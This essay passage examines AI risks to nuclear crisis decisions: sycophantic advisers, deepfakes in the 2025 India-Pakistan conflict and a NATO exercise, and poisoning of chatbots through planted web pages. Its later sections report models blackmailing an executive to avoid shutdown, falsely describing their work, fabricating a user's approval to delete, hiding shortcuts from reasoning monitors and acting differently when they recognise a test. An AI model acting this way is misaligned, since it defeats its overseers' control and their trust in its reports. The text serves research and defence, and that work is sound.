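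The concern extends beyond China. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, warns that sycophantic AI could become a commander's echo chamber and argues that such a system may well identify an unexpected possibility but fail to give it enough priority. In the United States, Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top American army officer in Korea, as saying that "Chat and I are really close lately". Taylor was talking about logistics and personal decisions, not whether North Korea was about to attack. Still, a commander who gets used to consulting a chatbot on small matters may well start using it for major decisions.

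### Asking the same question from both sides

In a hypothetical crisis, a rival has moved mobile missile launchers out of their bases and begun jamming some radio traffic, as it does every autumn at the start of an exercise. It has not called up reserves, and its leaders are still in the capital. A president convinced that an attack is coming says so to an AI adviser and asks for an assessment. A staff officer asks for the same assessment without giving a view.

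A sycophantic adviser would tell the president that the launchers and the jamming are consistent with preparations for a strike. It would give the staff officer the same facts, but add the yearly exercise and the missing reserves, and conclude that an attack is unlikely. Every sentence in both answers may be true. Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, quotes a paper that describes sycophancy as "a bias in the selection of the data people see", unlike hallucination, which introduces falsehoods. An analyst could therefore check the president's briefing line by line and find nothing wrong. The bias shows only when someone compares the two answers and sees that the conclusion changed with the person asking.

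For the comparison to be fair, the two requests must differ only in the opinion. If the president had asked for evidence that an attack was coming, a list of alarming evidence would be a proper answer. The UK researchers matched the content of their prompts for this reason. *SyPS* (2026) works on a similar principle, scoring each model by how far its answers shift when a neutral prompt becomes a confident one or a plea for reassurance.

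Staff can strengthen the test by adding a third version with reversed framing, in which the asker is convinced that no attack is coming. They should ask each version several times, in fresh sessions, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the adviser calls an attack likely in nine out of ten answers to the worried version, four out of ten to the neutral one and one out of ten to the sceptical one. The advice the president heard then mostly reflected the president's own opinion.

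If the count is nine out of ten for all three, the adviser isn't being sycophantic, but it may have misread the data or be steering everyone towards a strike. It may also be right. Reversed framing can't separate these possibilities, so staff who treat a steady answer as a confirmed one are misusing the test. Counts of ten, eight and six would suggest an adviser that leans towards alarm and also adjusts its answers to suit the asker.

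If a leader correctly believes an attack is coming, a sycophantic adviser's agreement is also correct, but it adds no information because the adviser would have agreed anyway. The test is therefore worth running even when the adviser's conclusion seems sound.

### Remedies, and why a fixed aim would survive them

Asking neutral questions is the simplest remedy, and the evidence for it is good. However, a frightened leader is unlikely to ask them. Staff or software could reword the leader's questions, but Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting might subtly change what the user meant. For example, "How long do we have before they strike?" assumes an attack and asks about time. Rewriting it as "Will they strike?" would remove the assumption but also drop the question of how much time is left.

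Hiding the leader's view from the adviser goes further. The Qwen result suggests that an instruction to ignore the view is not enough, so the adviser must never receive it. This requires a fresh session with no memory of earlier conversations, and an officer who does not pass the view on by accident. Even if each request were neutral, a series of requests about first-strike options would probably reveal what the leader was thinking.

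These precautions work against sycophancy because a sycophantic model adjusts its advice to the user's views. If training had instead left a model with a fixed preference for striking first, it could argue for a strike as easily in response to a neutral question as to a leading one. It would also give the same recommendation when the framing was reversed, and a hurried staff might find that consistency reassuring. Hiding the leader's view might help slightly, because the model would know less about which arguments would persuade that leader, but it could still choose what to include and what to leave out.

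Kwik's institute suggests training models on exchanges in which someone challenges a wrong assumption, and penalising inaccurate agreement. To apply that penalty, trainers must know which answers are inaccurate, which is possible for arithmetic or past battles but often not for a rival's intentions. If they penalise agreement too broadly, they may produce a model that disagrees reflexively, which would also be dangerous if it disputed a true warning.

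Anti-sycophancy training could even be misleading if an adviser has a fixed aim. An adviser whose aim was a strike would contradict a cautious president, hold its position when the president objected, and offer reasons. A sycophancy test would score this as independence. Flattery can also come from a hidden motive, and researchers have planted in a model a hidden motive that included flattering its graders. Passing a sycophancy test shows that an adviser doesn't simply follow its user, but staff would still have to find out what its aims are.

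## Deepfakes: a NATO planning exercise and the India-Pakistan conflict of 2025

An AI adviser that is accurate and free of sycophancy can still mislead a leader if another state has forged the material it reads. A leader can also see a forgery directly, on a phone or on television. In a NATO exercise in late 2025, planners watched a fake news video and ordered military action because of it, according to the company that made the video.

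### The planners who believed the video

The company, Reality Defender, sells software for detecting deepfakes. In *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, Rauschenbach describes working with two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the Communications and Information Agency. The participants, experienced war planners, had trustworthy analytical tools and data, which the company calls "good AI", alongside hostile AI tools and fabricated media, which the company had made. Detailed, verified reports showed no imminent threat, but the planners repeatedly ignored them in favour of a single video and ordered an attack on a fictional region.

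Rauschenbach concludes that armed forces need automated deepfake detection, which the company sells, at every level of command. The account doesn't say how many people took part or how many of them ordered the attack, and it mentions no control group that worked without the video. The planners were also exposed to hostile AI tools, so the video may not have been the only thing that misled them. People in an exercise expect something to happen, and organisers often use a mock news broadcast to announce the next event. Some planners may therefore have taken the video as the start of the scenario rather than as evidence to weigh.

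Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* retells the company's account without adding evidence. NATO seems not to have published its own results, though it has described the wider programme. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Cognitive Warfare* counts 20 research activities on the subject since 2022, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CogWar Newsletter* (2026) lists two more events in the same series for autumn 2026. The exercise shows that experienced planners can make this mistake, but we can't tell how often they would until NATO releases figures.

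Controlled experiments on officers would help, but the nearest ones tested AI recommendations, not deepfakes. *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, reports that the recommendations made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because people trusted what they could see for themselves. If planners generally trust what they see over a machine's assessment, a convincing video has an advantage over a written report.

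Members of the public are poor at spotting deepfakes. In *Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake*, 32.9% of people who watched a deepfake without a warning noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who watched only real videos. Exposing a fake may not undo its effect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week, but that would be too slow in a nuclear crisis.

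### What spread between India and Pakistan

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India launched missiles at sites across Pakistan. The two nuclear-armed states then fought for about 100 hours. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) studied the false material that circulated online during and just after the fighting. Of the 437 posts it examined on X, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction that the site's users write and attach.

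The table gives five of the most popular items. The figures for the stadium item come from Khan and colleagues, and the rest come from *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group.

| What people thought they saw | What it was | Views of one leading post | Correction on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Pakistani general admitting the loss of two jets | Old footage with altered sound | 824,800 | None |
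| Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | AI-altered video | 793,300 | Within a day |
| Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins | AI-generated image | 9.6 million | None by the time of the study |
| Karachi's port under attack | A plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Combat footage from a Pakistani government account | A clip from the video game Arma III | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |

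Two of the five involved no AI, and Khan and colleagues found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides.

The general was Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman. The altered video appeared on 8 May, and an account that monitors open sources warned the same day that it looked AI-altered, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) reported that by early the next afternoon the Indian fact-checking site BOOM had confirmation of this from Hany Farid, a forensic expert at Berkeley. That took less than a day, which is fast for journalism, but in the meantime Indian newspapers had reported the admission as news. At least two later removed their stories, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports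 based on fake video*.

There was no attack on Karachi's port, but an intelligence analyst counting sources would have found social media, video, television and the port itself in agreement that one had happened. On 8 May a Hindu nationalist account claimed that the whole port was "in ashes". Other accounts added the crash footage and old press photographs of an Indian aircraft carrier, and at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack. On 9 May the port's official account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, in a post that the port blamed on a hacker.

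The false report most directly related to nuclear weapons spread on the night of 12 May, after the ceasefire. Several Indian accounts claimed that a radiation leak had caused a medical emergency in Pakistan. They used hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic, and one account, The Jaipur Dialogues, added a forged Pakistani government letter confirming the leak. The posts were nearly identical and appeared at around midnight, so Khan and colleagues concluded that the accounts had coordinated. If such a letter had appeared during the fighting, it might have persuaded officials that a strike had hit Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

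The Jaipur Dialogues had earlier urged its 462,700 followers to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". The original maker of most items is unknown. Many of the Indian posts portrayed India as winning to Indian audiences, not to Pakistani leaders, so much of this material was not hostile deception in the strict sense. The danger was that an Indian leader would become overconfident, or face pressure from a public that believed its navy had destroyed Karachi's port.

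### Did the fakes reach decision-makers?

Kiren Rijiju, a minister in India's national government, shared a report of the attack on Karachi that used a photograph from a 2023 naval drill. There is no public evidence that any fabricated item changed a military order on either side, though such evidence would probably be secret.

A better-documented case of fake video and a leader misinformed about a war comes from Russia. In October 2026 Russian commanders told Vladimir Putin that they had captured the Ukrainian town of Dobropillia. The defence ministry then released drone footage of soldiers waving Russian flags there. In one clip the flag suddenly changes direction. A specialist in open-source investigation told the Financial Times that this could only mean manipulation, according to The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories*. Ukrainian forces still held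 positions in the town in November.

The commanders made their claim before the clip appeared, so the clip probably did not cause Putin's belief, but it could have kept him from doubting it. A person familiar with Putin's thinking told the newspaper that each rank passes an exaggerated success to the next, and that new orders then assume the army holds ground it has already lost. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, identified 35 suspect videos. Știrile ProTV's *Victorii false ale Rusiei* reports that the institute's analyst thinks opportunistic units and bloggers made them, rather than a central campaign, and that it's unclear who made the Dobropillia clip.

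Putin was deceived here by his own subordinates, not by a foreign state or an AI adviser. They had much the same reason as the KGB officers who sent Moscow alarming reports in the 1980s. Anyone tracing a suspicious video in a crisis should therefore consider that it could have come from their own side as well as from the rival.

### The fake Marco Rubio

In the summer of 2025 an impersonator used AI to copy the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. According to The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*, foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress received voice messages and texts over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and a few replied before security teams found that the messages were fake. SOFREP's *Deepfake Season Is Here, and It’s Targeting Power* reports that the FBI has warned of continuing campaigns of this kind, which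 try to build rapport and then gain access to accounts, contacts or sensitive information.

The impersonator seems to have wanted information rather than a war. Still, a fake voice message would suit a crisis better than a viral video does. Thousands of people saw the fake Chaudhry, and some of them knew how to check it. A foreign minister who receives a voice message hears it alone, and may want to keep it secret. But the message is easier to check, because the minister can call the State Department on a number that the ministry already holds. An impostor would find it much harder to take over both ends of an established line than to copy a voice.

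### Forgeries meant for machines

A forger may only need to fool software if software reads the image first. Suppose an AI adviser scans commercial satellite images and reports the number of missile launchers outside their shelters. A hostile state could supply an image with launchers added, perhaps through a news site or a friendly government. The leader would see only the reported number, not the image. Ordinary tools can generate such an image. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) proposes making artificial pictures of military aircraft to train air-defence crews.

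Satellite images are in some respects easier to check than video, because geometry constrains them. An object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h*/tan(*e*) on flat ground, where *e* is the sun's angle above the horizon. If the sun was at 40 degrees at the image's stated time, a building 10 metres high should have a shadow about 12 metres long. A launcher pasted in from an image taken with the sun at 25 degrees would have a shadow almost twice as long for its height. A careful forger would correct this, so photographing the site again with a satellite the forger doesn't control is a stronger check, though the launchers may have moved by then.

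Web pages are easier to forge. The so-called Pravda network publishes large amounts of pro-Russian material across some 50 countries, apparently in part to reach AI models, according to Dagens' *How AI became a weapon in Ukraine’s information war*. Developers may train a model on such a page, in which case the model learns the false claim, or the model may find the page while searching the web to answer a question. In both cases the hostile state only has to publish text and doesn't need the access required to alter the model itself.

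In a test of several chatbots that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published in October 2025, almost one-fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, according to AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*. An answer may quote Russian state media to report Russia's position, so a citation doesn't prove deception, but the figure shows that such material reaches the answers. The risk is probably greatest when a story is new and few reliable outlets have covered it, as in the first hour of a crisis.

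Repetition makes the problem worse. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike written for an exercise, a second turns it into a briefing and a third retrieves it as background. The label "exercise" gets lost along the way, and an officer receives three reports that seem to agree. AI systems could repeat a claim from a single planted web page in the same way, and the adviser would then truthfully report that several documents support it.

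### What detectors can and cannot do

Detection software looks for traces that editing or generation leaves in a file. Its accuracy depends heavily on the forgery, so a single figure would mean little. For *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?*, NewsMeter ran the audio of the Chaudhry video through seven classifiers. Five returned a high score for synthetic audio and two did not, although the clip was certainly fake. In the Russian case, Antena 3's *Generalii ruși îl păcălesc pe Putin că e „victorios* reports that analysts felt highly certain about only 10 of the 35 videos and thought they had missed others because of the limits of detection software.

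Deepfake detectors can be very useful on individual files. After the conflict, a video appeared to show an Indian commander admitting the loss of four Rafale jets. Dawn's *Viral video does not show Indian army chief admitting to losing* reports that a forensic tool detected likely manipulation from 27.5 seconds into the clip, close to where the lips stopped matching the words. Forgers often attach a false ending to a real speech, so a viewer who recognises the opening may trust the rest.

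Even a good deepfake detector can't settle whether a clip is genuine. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. If an intelligence agency runs it on 1,000 clips, of which 10 are fake, it will flag about 9 fakes and 50 genuine clips, so a flagged clip is probably genuine. If half the clips are fake, as might be true of sensational videos during a war, a flagged clip is fake about 95% of the time, but roughly one in ten of the clips that pass is fake too. A state preparing an important forgery could also test it against commercial detectors and release it only once it passed.

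Even a perfect deepfake detector would have passed the Philadelphia crash video posted during the India-Pakistan conflict, because the footage was genuine and only the caption was false. A search for earlier copies of the same images would have exposed the false caption, which may be why the post received a correction so quickly.

Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether claims were true, but ISD found that Grok could not keep up with events. Official statements were also contradictory or missing, so an AI adviser that compared them would have had little reliable evidence. India, for example, did not confirm that it had lost any fighter jets until almost a month after the fighting began.

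### Tracing where a report came from

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, explains how a public fake could affect a nuclear decision. If American sensors detect a threat, officials try to confirm it from secret and public sources, which may include satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and the foreign press. A forged speech released during a Russian missile test could make the test look like an attack. The president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement, also carries a phone and sometimes reposts deepfakes.

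Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, partly because no one has data from a real nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train a detection system on missile tests, space tracking and artificial examples instead. Even with AI kept out of these systems, a leader could still watch a fake video, so Dumbacher also proposes better records of where information came from (its provenance). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American government, already labels reports with machine-generated content.

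A provenance record for a video might include the device that made it, the time, each later edit and a digital signature that no longer matches if someone changes the file. The record can show that the file is the one a camera or ministry signed, but it can't rule out that the scene was staged. Most footage from a war zone will have no such record. An AI adviser must also keep the record when it summarises footage, so that an officer can trace a sentence in a briefing back to the original file.

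Following that trail helps separate hostile deception from the other routes. Suppose an adviser reports that a rival's president has ordered mobilisation, and a staff officer asks for the source. If no recording or document exists, the adviser has invented the order. If the source is a genuine speech about a routine exercise, the adviser has misread it. If a recording clearly shows the president giving the order, but the rival's own channels have no trace of it and the first copy came from an anonymous account, a forgery is likely. An adviser that was given ten reports and passed on only the forged one also needs investigating, since it may have been sycophantic or had an aim of its own.

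A single uncorroborated source is a warning sign, but a weak one early in a crisis, because true reports often begin with a single source too. Convenient timing can also raise suspicion. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, summarises Polina Sinovets's argument that the false accusation was meant to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance and to deter attacks on 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops retreating from Kherson. The accusation came when Russia most needed it. But states also carry out real attacks when it suits them, so convenient timing is a reason to check a report, not to reject it.

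The best check is information collected by a different method. The commander of a Ukrainian corps disproved a video's claim that Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Sviatohirsk by going there in person. A forged speech has no effect on radar, so the equivalent check in a missile crisis is direct sensor data, like the data that exposed the false alarm of 1979.

Hotlines let a leader ask the supposed speaker directly whether a speech is genuine. Dumbacher notes that Washington has a hotline with Moscow but not with Beijing, a gap that the incident channel agreed in September 2026 may partly fill. Because voices can be faked, as in the Rubio case, such a line should authenticate the connection rather than rely on someone recognising a voice. The rival may lie about its intentions, but it can credibly deny a forged speech if its forces are visibly staying in their bases.

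All these checks take time. Dumbacher suggests requiring a period for intelligence staff to validate information before a decision, and consultation with congressional leaders before any nuclear first strike. Dumbacher argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because it could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. This is persuasive for a country with missile submarines at sea, but a government that fears losing most of its weapons in a first strike would find it harder to wait.

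### Mistaking real evidence for fake

Training people to distrust video also makes genuine footage easier to deny. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender. His office disowned it at once and could point out that it had warned of such a video before the war, according to Brookings (2023). The warning worked well, but a government could issue the same kind of warning before doing something it wanted to deny, then dismiss real footage as the predicted fake.

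Ordinary users already make this mistake without any help. Researchers who examined nearly 5,000 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 found many that wrongly called real war footage deepfakes, Gizmodo reported. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, argues that motivated reasoning, in which people's loyalties shape what they accept as real, best explains how the public there reacted. A president who expects an attack might similarly accept a forged threat and reject a genuine video of the rival's troops going home.

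In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads American special operations forces, warned that AI fakes were eroding commanders' confidence in digital information generally, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. Forgeries that fool no one could still help a hostile state by making its opponent slow to believe a true warning or a sincere offer to stand down.

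Staff can reduce the danger by reporting "unverified" and "fake" as separate findings. If a clip has no provenance record and an inconclusive detector score, staff should tell the leader that it is unverified, what would show whether it is real, and how long that would take.

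## Models that mislead the people they work for: laboratory and training evidence

Tracing a video to its source won't help if the AI adviser is steering its users towards its own aim. There is no public record of this happening in a nuclear crisis. But in experiments AI models have threatened the people they worked for, and in training and everyday use they have told users things that contradicted the models' own written reasoning.

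### The blackmail experiments of June 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment", in which a model working for an organisation knowingly acts against it. The researchers put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, where each could read employees' emails and send its own. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an extramarital affair.

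Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to CNAS, the experiments tested two kinds of pressure: a threat to decommission the model, and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's instructions.

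A conflict over goals is the more likely of the two in nuclear advice. Suppose staff tell an AI adviser to help protect the country's missiles from a surprise attack, and the president later decides to stand some of the missiles down as a concession. An adviser that kept following its first instruction might start leaving out reports that favour the concession. Nobody would have told it to defeat the president's policy, but it would have adopted that aim to serve the goal staff gave it.

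The experiments show that models would act against the people they worked for, but not that they could do so unnoticed for weeks. An executive who receives a blackmail threat, for example, knows about it.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived because it put the threat and the means of stopping it in the same inbox and left the model few other ways out. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* describes a similar test of Claude Opus 4 a month earlier, in which the instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. That instruction may have nudged it towards scheming. The researchers conceded that a model in real use was unlikely to meet so many cues at once, but defended the tests as a way to find dangerous behaviour before it does harm outside the laboratory. CNAS notes that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in real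 use, but still considers the results a failure because they limit what developers can promise about less contrived situations.

The critics are right that 96% is not a forecast, but their objection is weaker for a nuclear crisis than for office work, because a real crisis combines extreme stakes, a deadline and sudden changes of instruction. Staff would still have little reason to tell an AI adviser that they were about to delete it.

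### False reports in everyday work

The evidence from everyday work is less dramatic but harder to dismiss. OpenAI compared the answers of GPT-5, released in August 2025, with the reasoning the model wrote before answering. If the reasoning records that a search failed and the answer cites what the search found, the model had accurate information and told the user something else. A reader can't tell this from the answer alone, because an invented citation looks the same whether it came from confusion or deceit.

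OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) that, in conversations representative of real use, it found deception in 2.1% of the answers GPT-5 gave after reasoning. The rate for an earlier model, o3, was 4.8%. The cases listed by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) include fabricated facts and citations, and claims to have taken actions that GPT-5 had not taken.

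Anthropic measures something similar during training, and its *System Card* (2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. On tasks shared with its predecessors, the model's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of training episodes, against 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. The counting software flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

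Even a rate of 0.18% per request adds up over a crisis. If a staff made 500 requests at that rate, the chance of at least one false report would be 1 − 0.9982⁵⁰⁰, or about 59%. For example, the adviser might say it had compared all 40 satellite images of a missile base when it had compared only 12. Training tasks are not crisis briefings, so the true chance could be much higher or lower, but an officer should still ask to see the adviser's work rather than rely on its description of it.

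Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete something. It quoted the user giving permission, but the user had never written those words. Cases of working around restrictions made up less than 0.01% of the monitored activity, and Anthropic says they served the user's task rather than any independent goal. Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception.

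These cases fit the definition of misaligned manipulation only loosely, because the models misled people mostly to finish their task or to appear to have finished it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, thinks this behaviour is what should worry us. He argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. An adviser with that habit could be dangerous without having any view about nuclear war, because it might have learned that generals reward confident answers.

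Anthropic's system card also shows how such a habit can start. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing its way in. The model then tried to guess a login every time Anthropic tested it on tasks that had not rewarded guessing. Anthropic found that around half of its training environments for computer use either rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to cheat, and withdrew them from future training until it could improve them.

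CNAS suggests that misalignment may be more likely in defence work than elsewhere. Conflict produces situations unlike anything in training, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Stories in training data about AI turning on its makers, such as HAL 9000, seem to contribute to misaligned behaviour, and stories about military AI turning on its operators are common. An AI defence adviser must also keep secrets and perhaps help deceive an enemy, without becoming secretive or deceptive towards its own side.

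An AI adviser may also make false statements because its administrators instructed it to. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to make deliberately false statements when its standing instructions called for them and it judged the harm to be low. Investigators should therefore read the administrators' instructions before blaming training.

### How training can hide the evidence

Written reasoning helps to expose deception only if the model still writes down what it is doing. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the model stopped doing so. The training penalised shortcuts, ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

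*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

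The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and only the second option let it keep the extra score. It could therefore have learned to stop mentioning them without planning to hide anything. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

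Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released that month, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

A defence ministry could cause the same problem through its purchasing. CNAS warns that if government buyers punish models for suspicious reasoning, developers will have an incentive to train models to produce cleaner reasoning rather than to behave better. A ministry might reject a model whose reasoning once included the option of misleading an officer, then buy a competing model that misleads officers more often but shows no sign of it in its reasoning.

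Reasoning can become less useful even without such a penalty. In June 2026 Anthropic described the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as denser and harder to interpret. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, controls what appears in its reasoning more reliably than almost all earlier Claude models, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but its performance on hard tasks then suffers. That drop in performance offers some protection on a task such as reconciling radar, satellite and intelligence data, but less against a slanted summary, which is easy to write.

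*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that monitoring a model's reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and that the evaluating models often belong to the same family as the model under test. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, for example, Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the investigators. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence if they share a mistaken assumption.

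### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can make a dangerous model look safe. In the blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

That gap doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, because something else connected with refusing might have led it to call the scenario a test. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment, described by CNAS, on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with evaluation awareness, it misbehaved more often.

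On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Sonnet 4 showed signs of suspecting that it was being tested less than 10% of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so more than 80% of the time. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Anthropic said the model had often recognised the tests, so it did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

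Developers have not solved this since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models. According to the card for Mythos 5, the model does not always voice such awareness, so counting its remarks gives too low a figure. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

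Awareness of a grader during training is a related problem. Early in training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding tasks, though nobody had told it about one. At the end of training, it did so in around 5% of the tasks meant to teach it good conduct. Anthropic acknowledges that the lower figure is more worrying, because a model that thinks about who is grading its conduct may learn to behave well only for the grader.

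Sometimes a model's reasoning shows that it behaved well for a doubtful reason. Mowshowitz quotes Gemini 4 Argon declining to cheat because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It's unclear whether the model would have cheated if it hadn't expected to be written about.

An AI nuclear adviser would be especially hard to test. A warning of incoming enemy missiles looks like fiction to a model, because almost every such warning it has read came from a novel, an exercise or a historical account. The adviser might therefore behave well in every rehearsal and differently in a real crisis. It might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise and recommend bolder action than it otherwise would.

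Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 involved about 4,100 sessions in which another model probed it in simulated situations. Anthropic lists several blind spots, including simulations with flaws that reveal the test, very long tasks, and situations where several models work together. Outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's own tests, caught some recent incidents. An audit that finds little is therefore helpful evidence about common misbehaviour, but weak evidence about something a model might do once, under extreme conditions.

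### Could an adviser change a leader's mind?

A misaligned adviser can't do much harm unless people act on what it tells them. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well 19 AI models could persuade people on 707 political issues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and most of them discussed these issues with a model that the researchers had told to persuade them.

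Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive general approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Across more than 466,000 fact-checked claims, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

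This pattern is worrying for nuclear advice, because an intelligence briefing is a dense series of factual claims that a busy reader can't check one by one. The small effect of tailoring also suggests that hiding a leader's views from an adviser, which helps against sycophancy, would do little to stop deliberate persuasion. However, the loss of accuracy gives staff a way to detect it, since anyone with access to the original reports can expose a case for a strike that depends on invented facts.

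The study measured how well models can persuade when told to, not whether they would try unprompted. Its participants also had little at stake. Shifting a few points on a policy question after chatting with a machine is very different from ordering a nuclear launch. Presidents usually have firm views about their rivals, and they have advisers who disagree with one another.

A leader in a crisis may be easier to mislead than a volunteer in a study, because the leader has less time and may trust a classified system more than a chatbot. Staff protect the leader only if they form their own views. If the intelligence officer, the military aide and the national security adviser have all used the same AI adviser, the leader may hear the same argument from all three. An AI adviser trying to steer the decision might also more easily persuade a tired analyst who writes the first summary than the president,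 who would then hear the claim from a trusted human.

Developers' tests have been inconclusive so far. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the result fell in the range it associates with higher manipulation risk. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish between strong models. A better experiment would give officers with real staffs a misleading adviser and an honest one, without telling them which was which, and compare the decisions they made with each.

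### How likely is it?

Christiano gave the most prominent recent warning in Toronto in November 2026, when he told an audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with no one able to stop them. He thinks the chance would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects more caution than that, but considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic government action.

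In September, Christiano estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He admits that any such number is a subjective judgment. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, said a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

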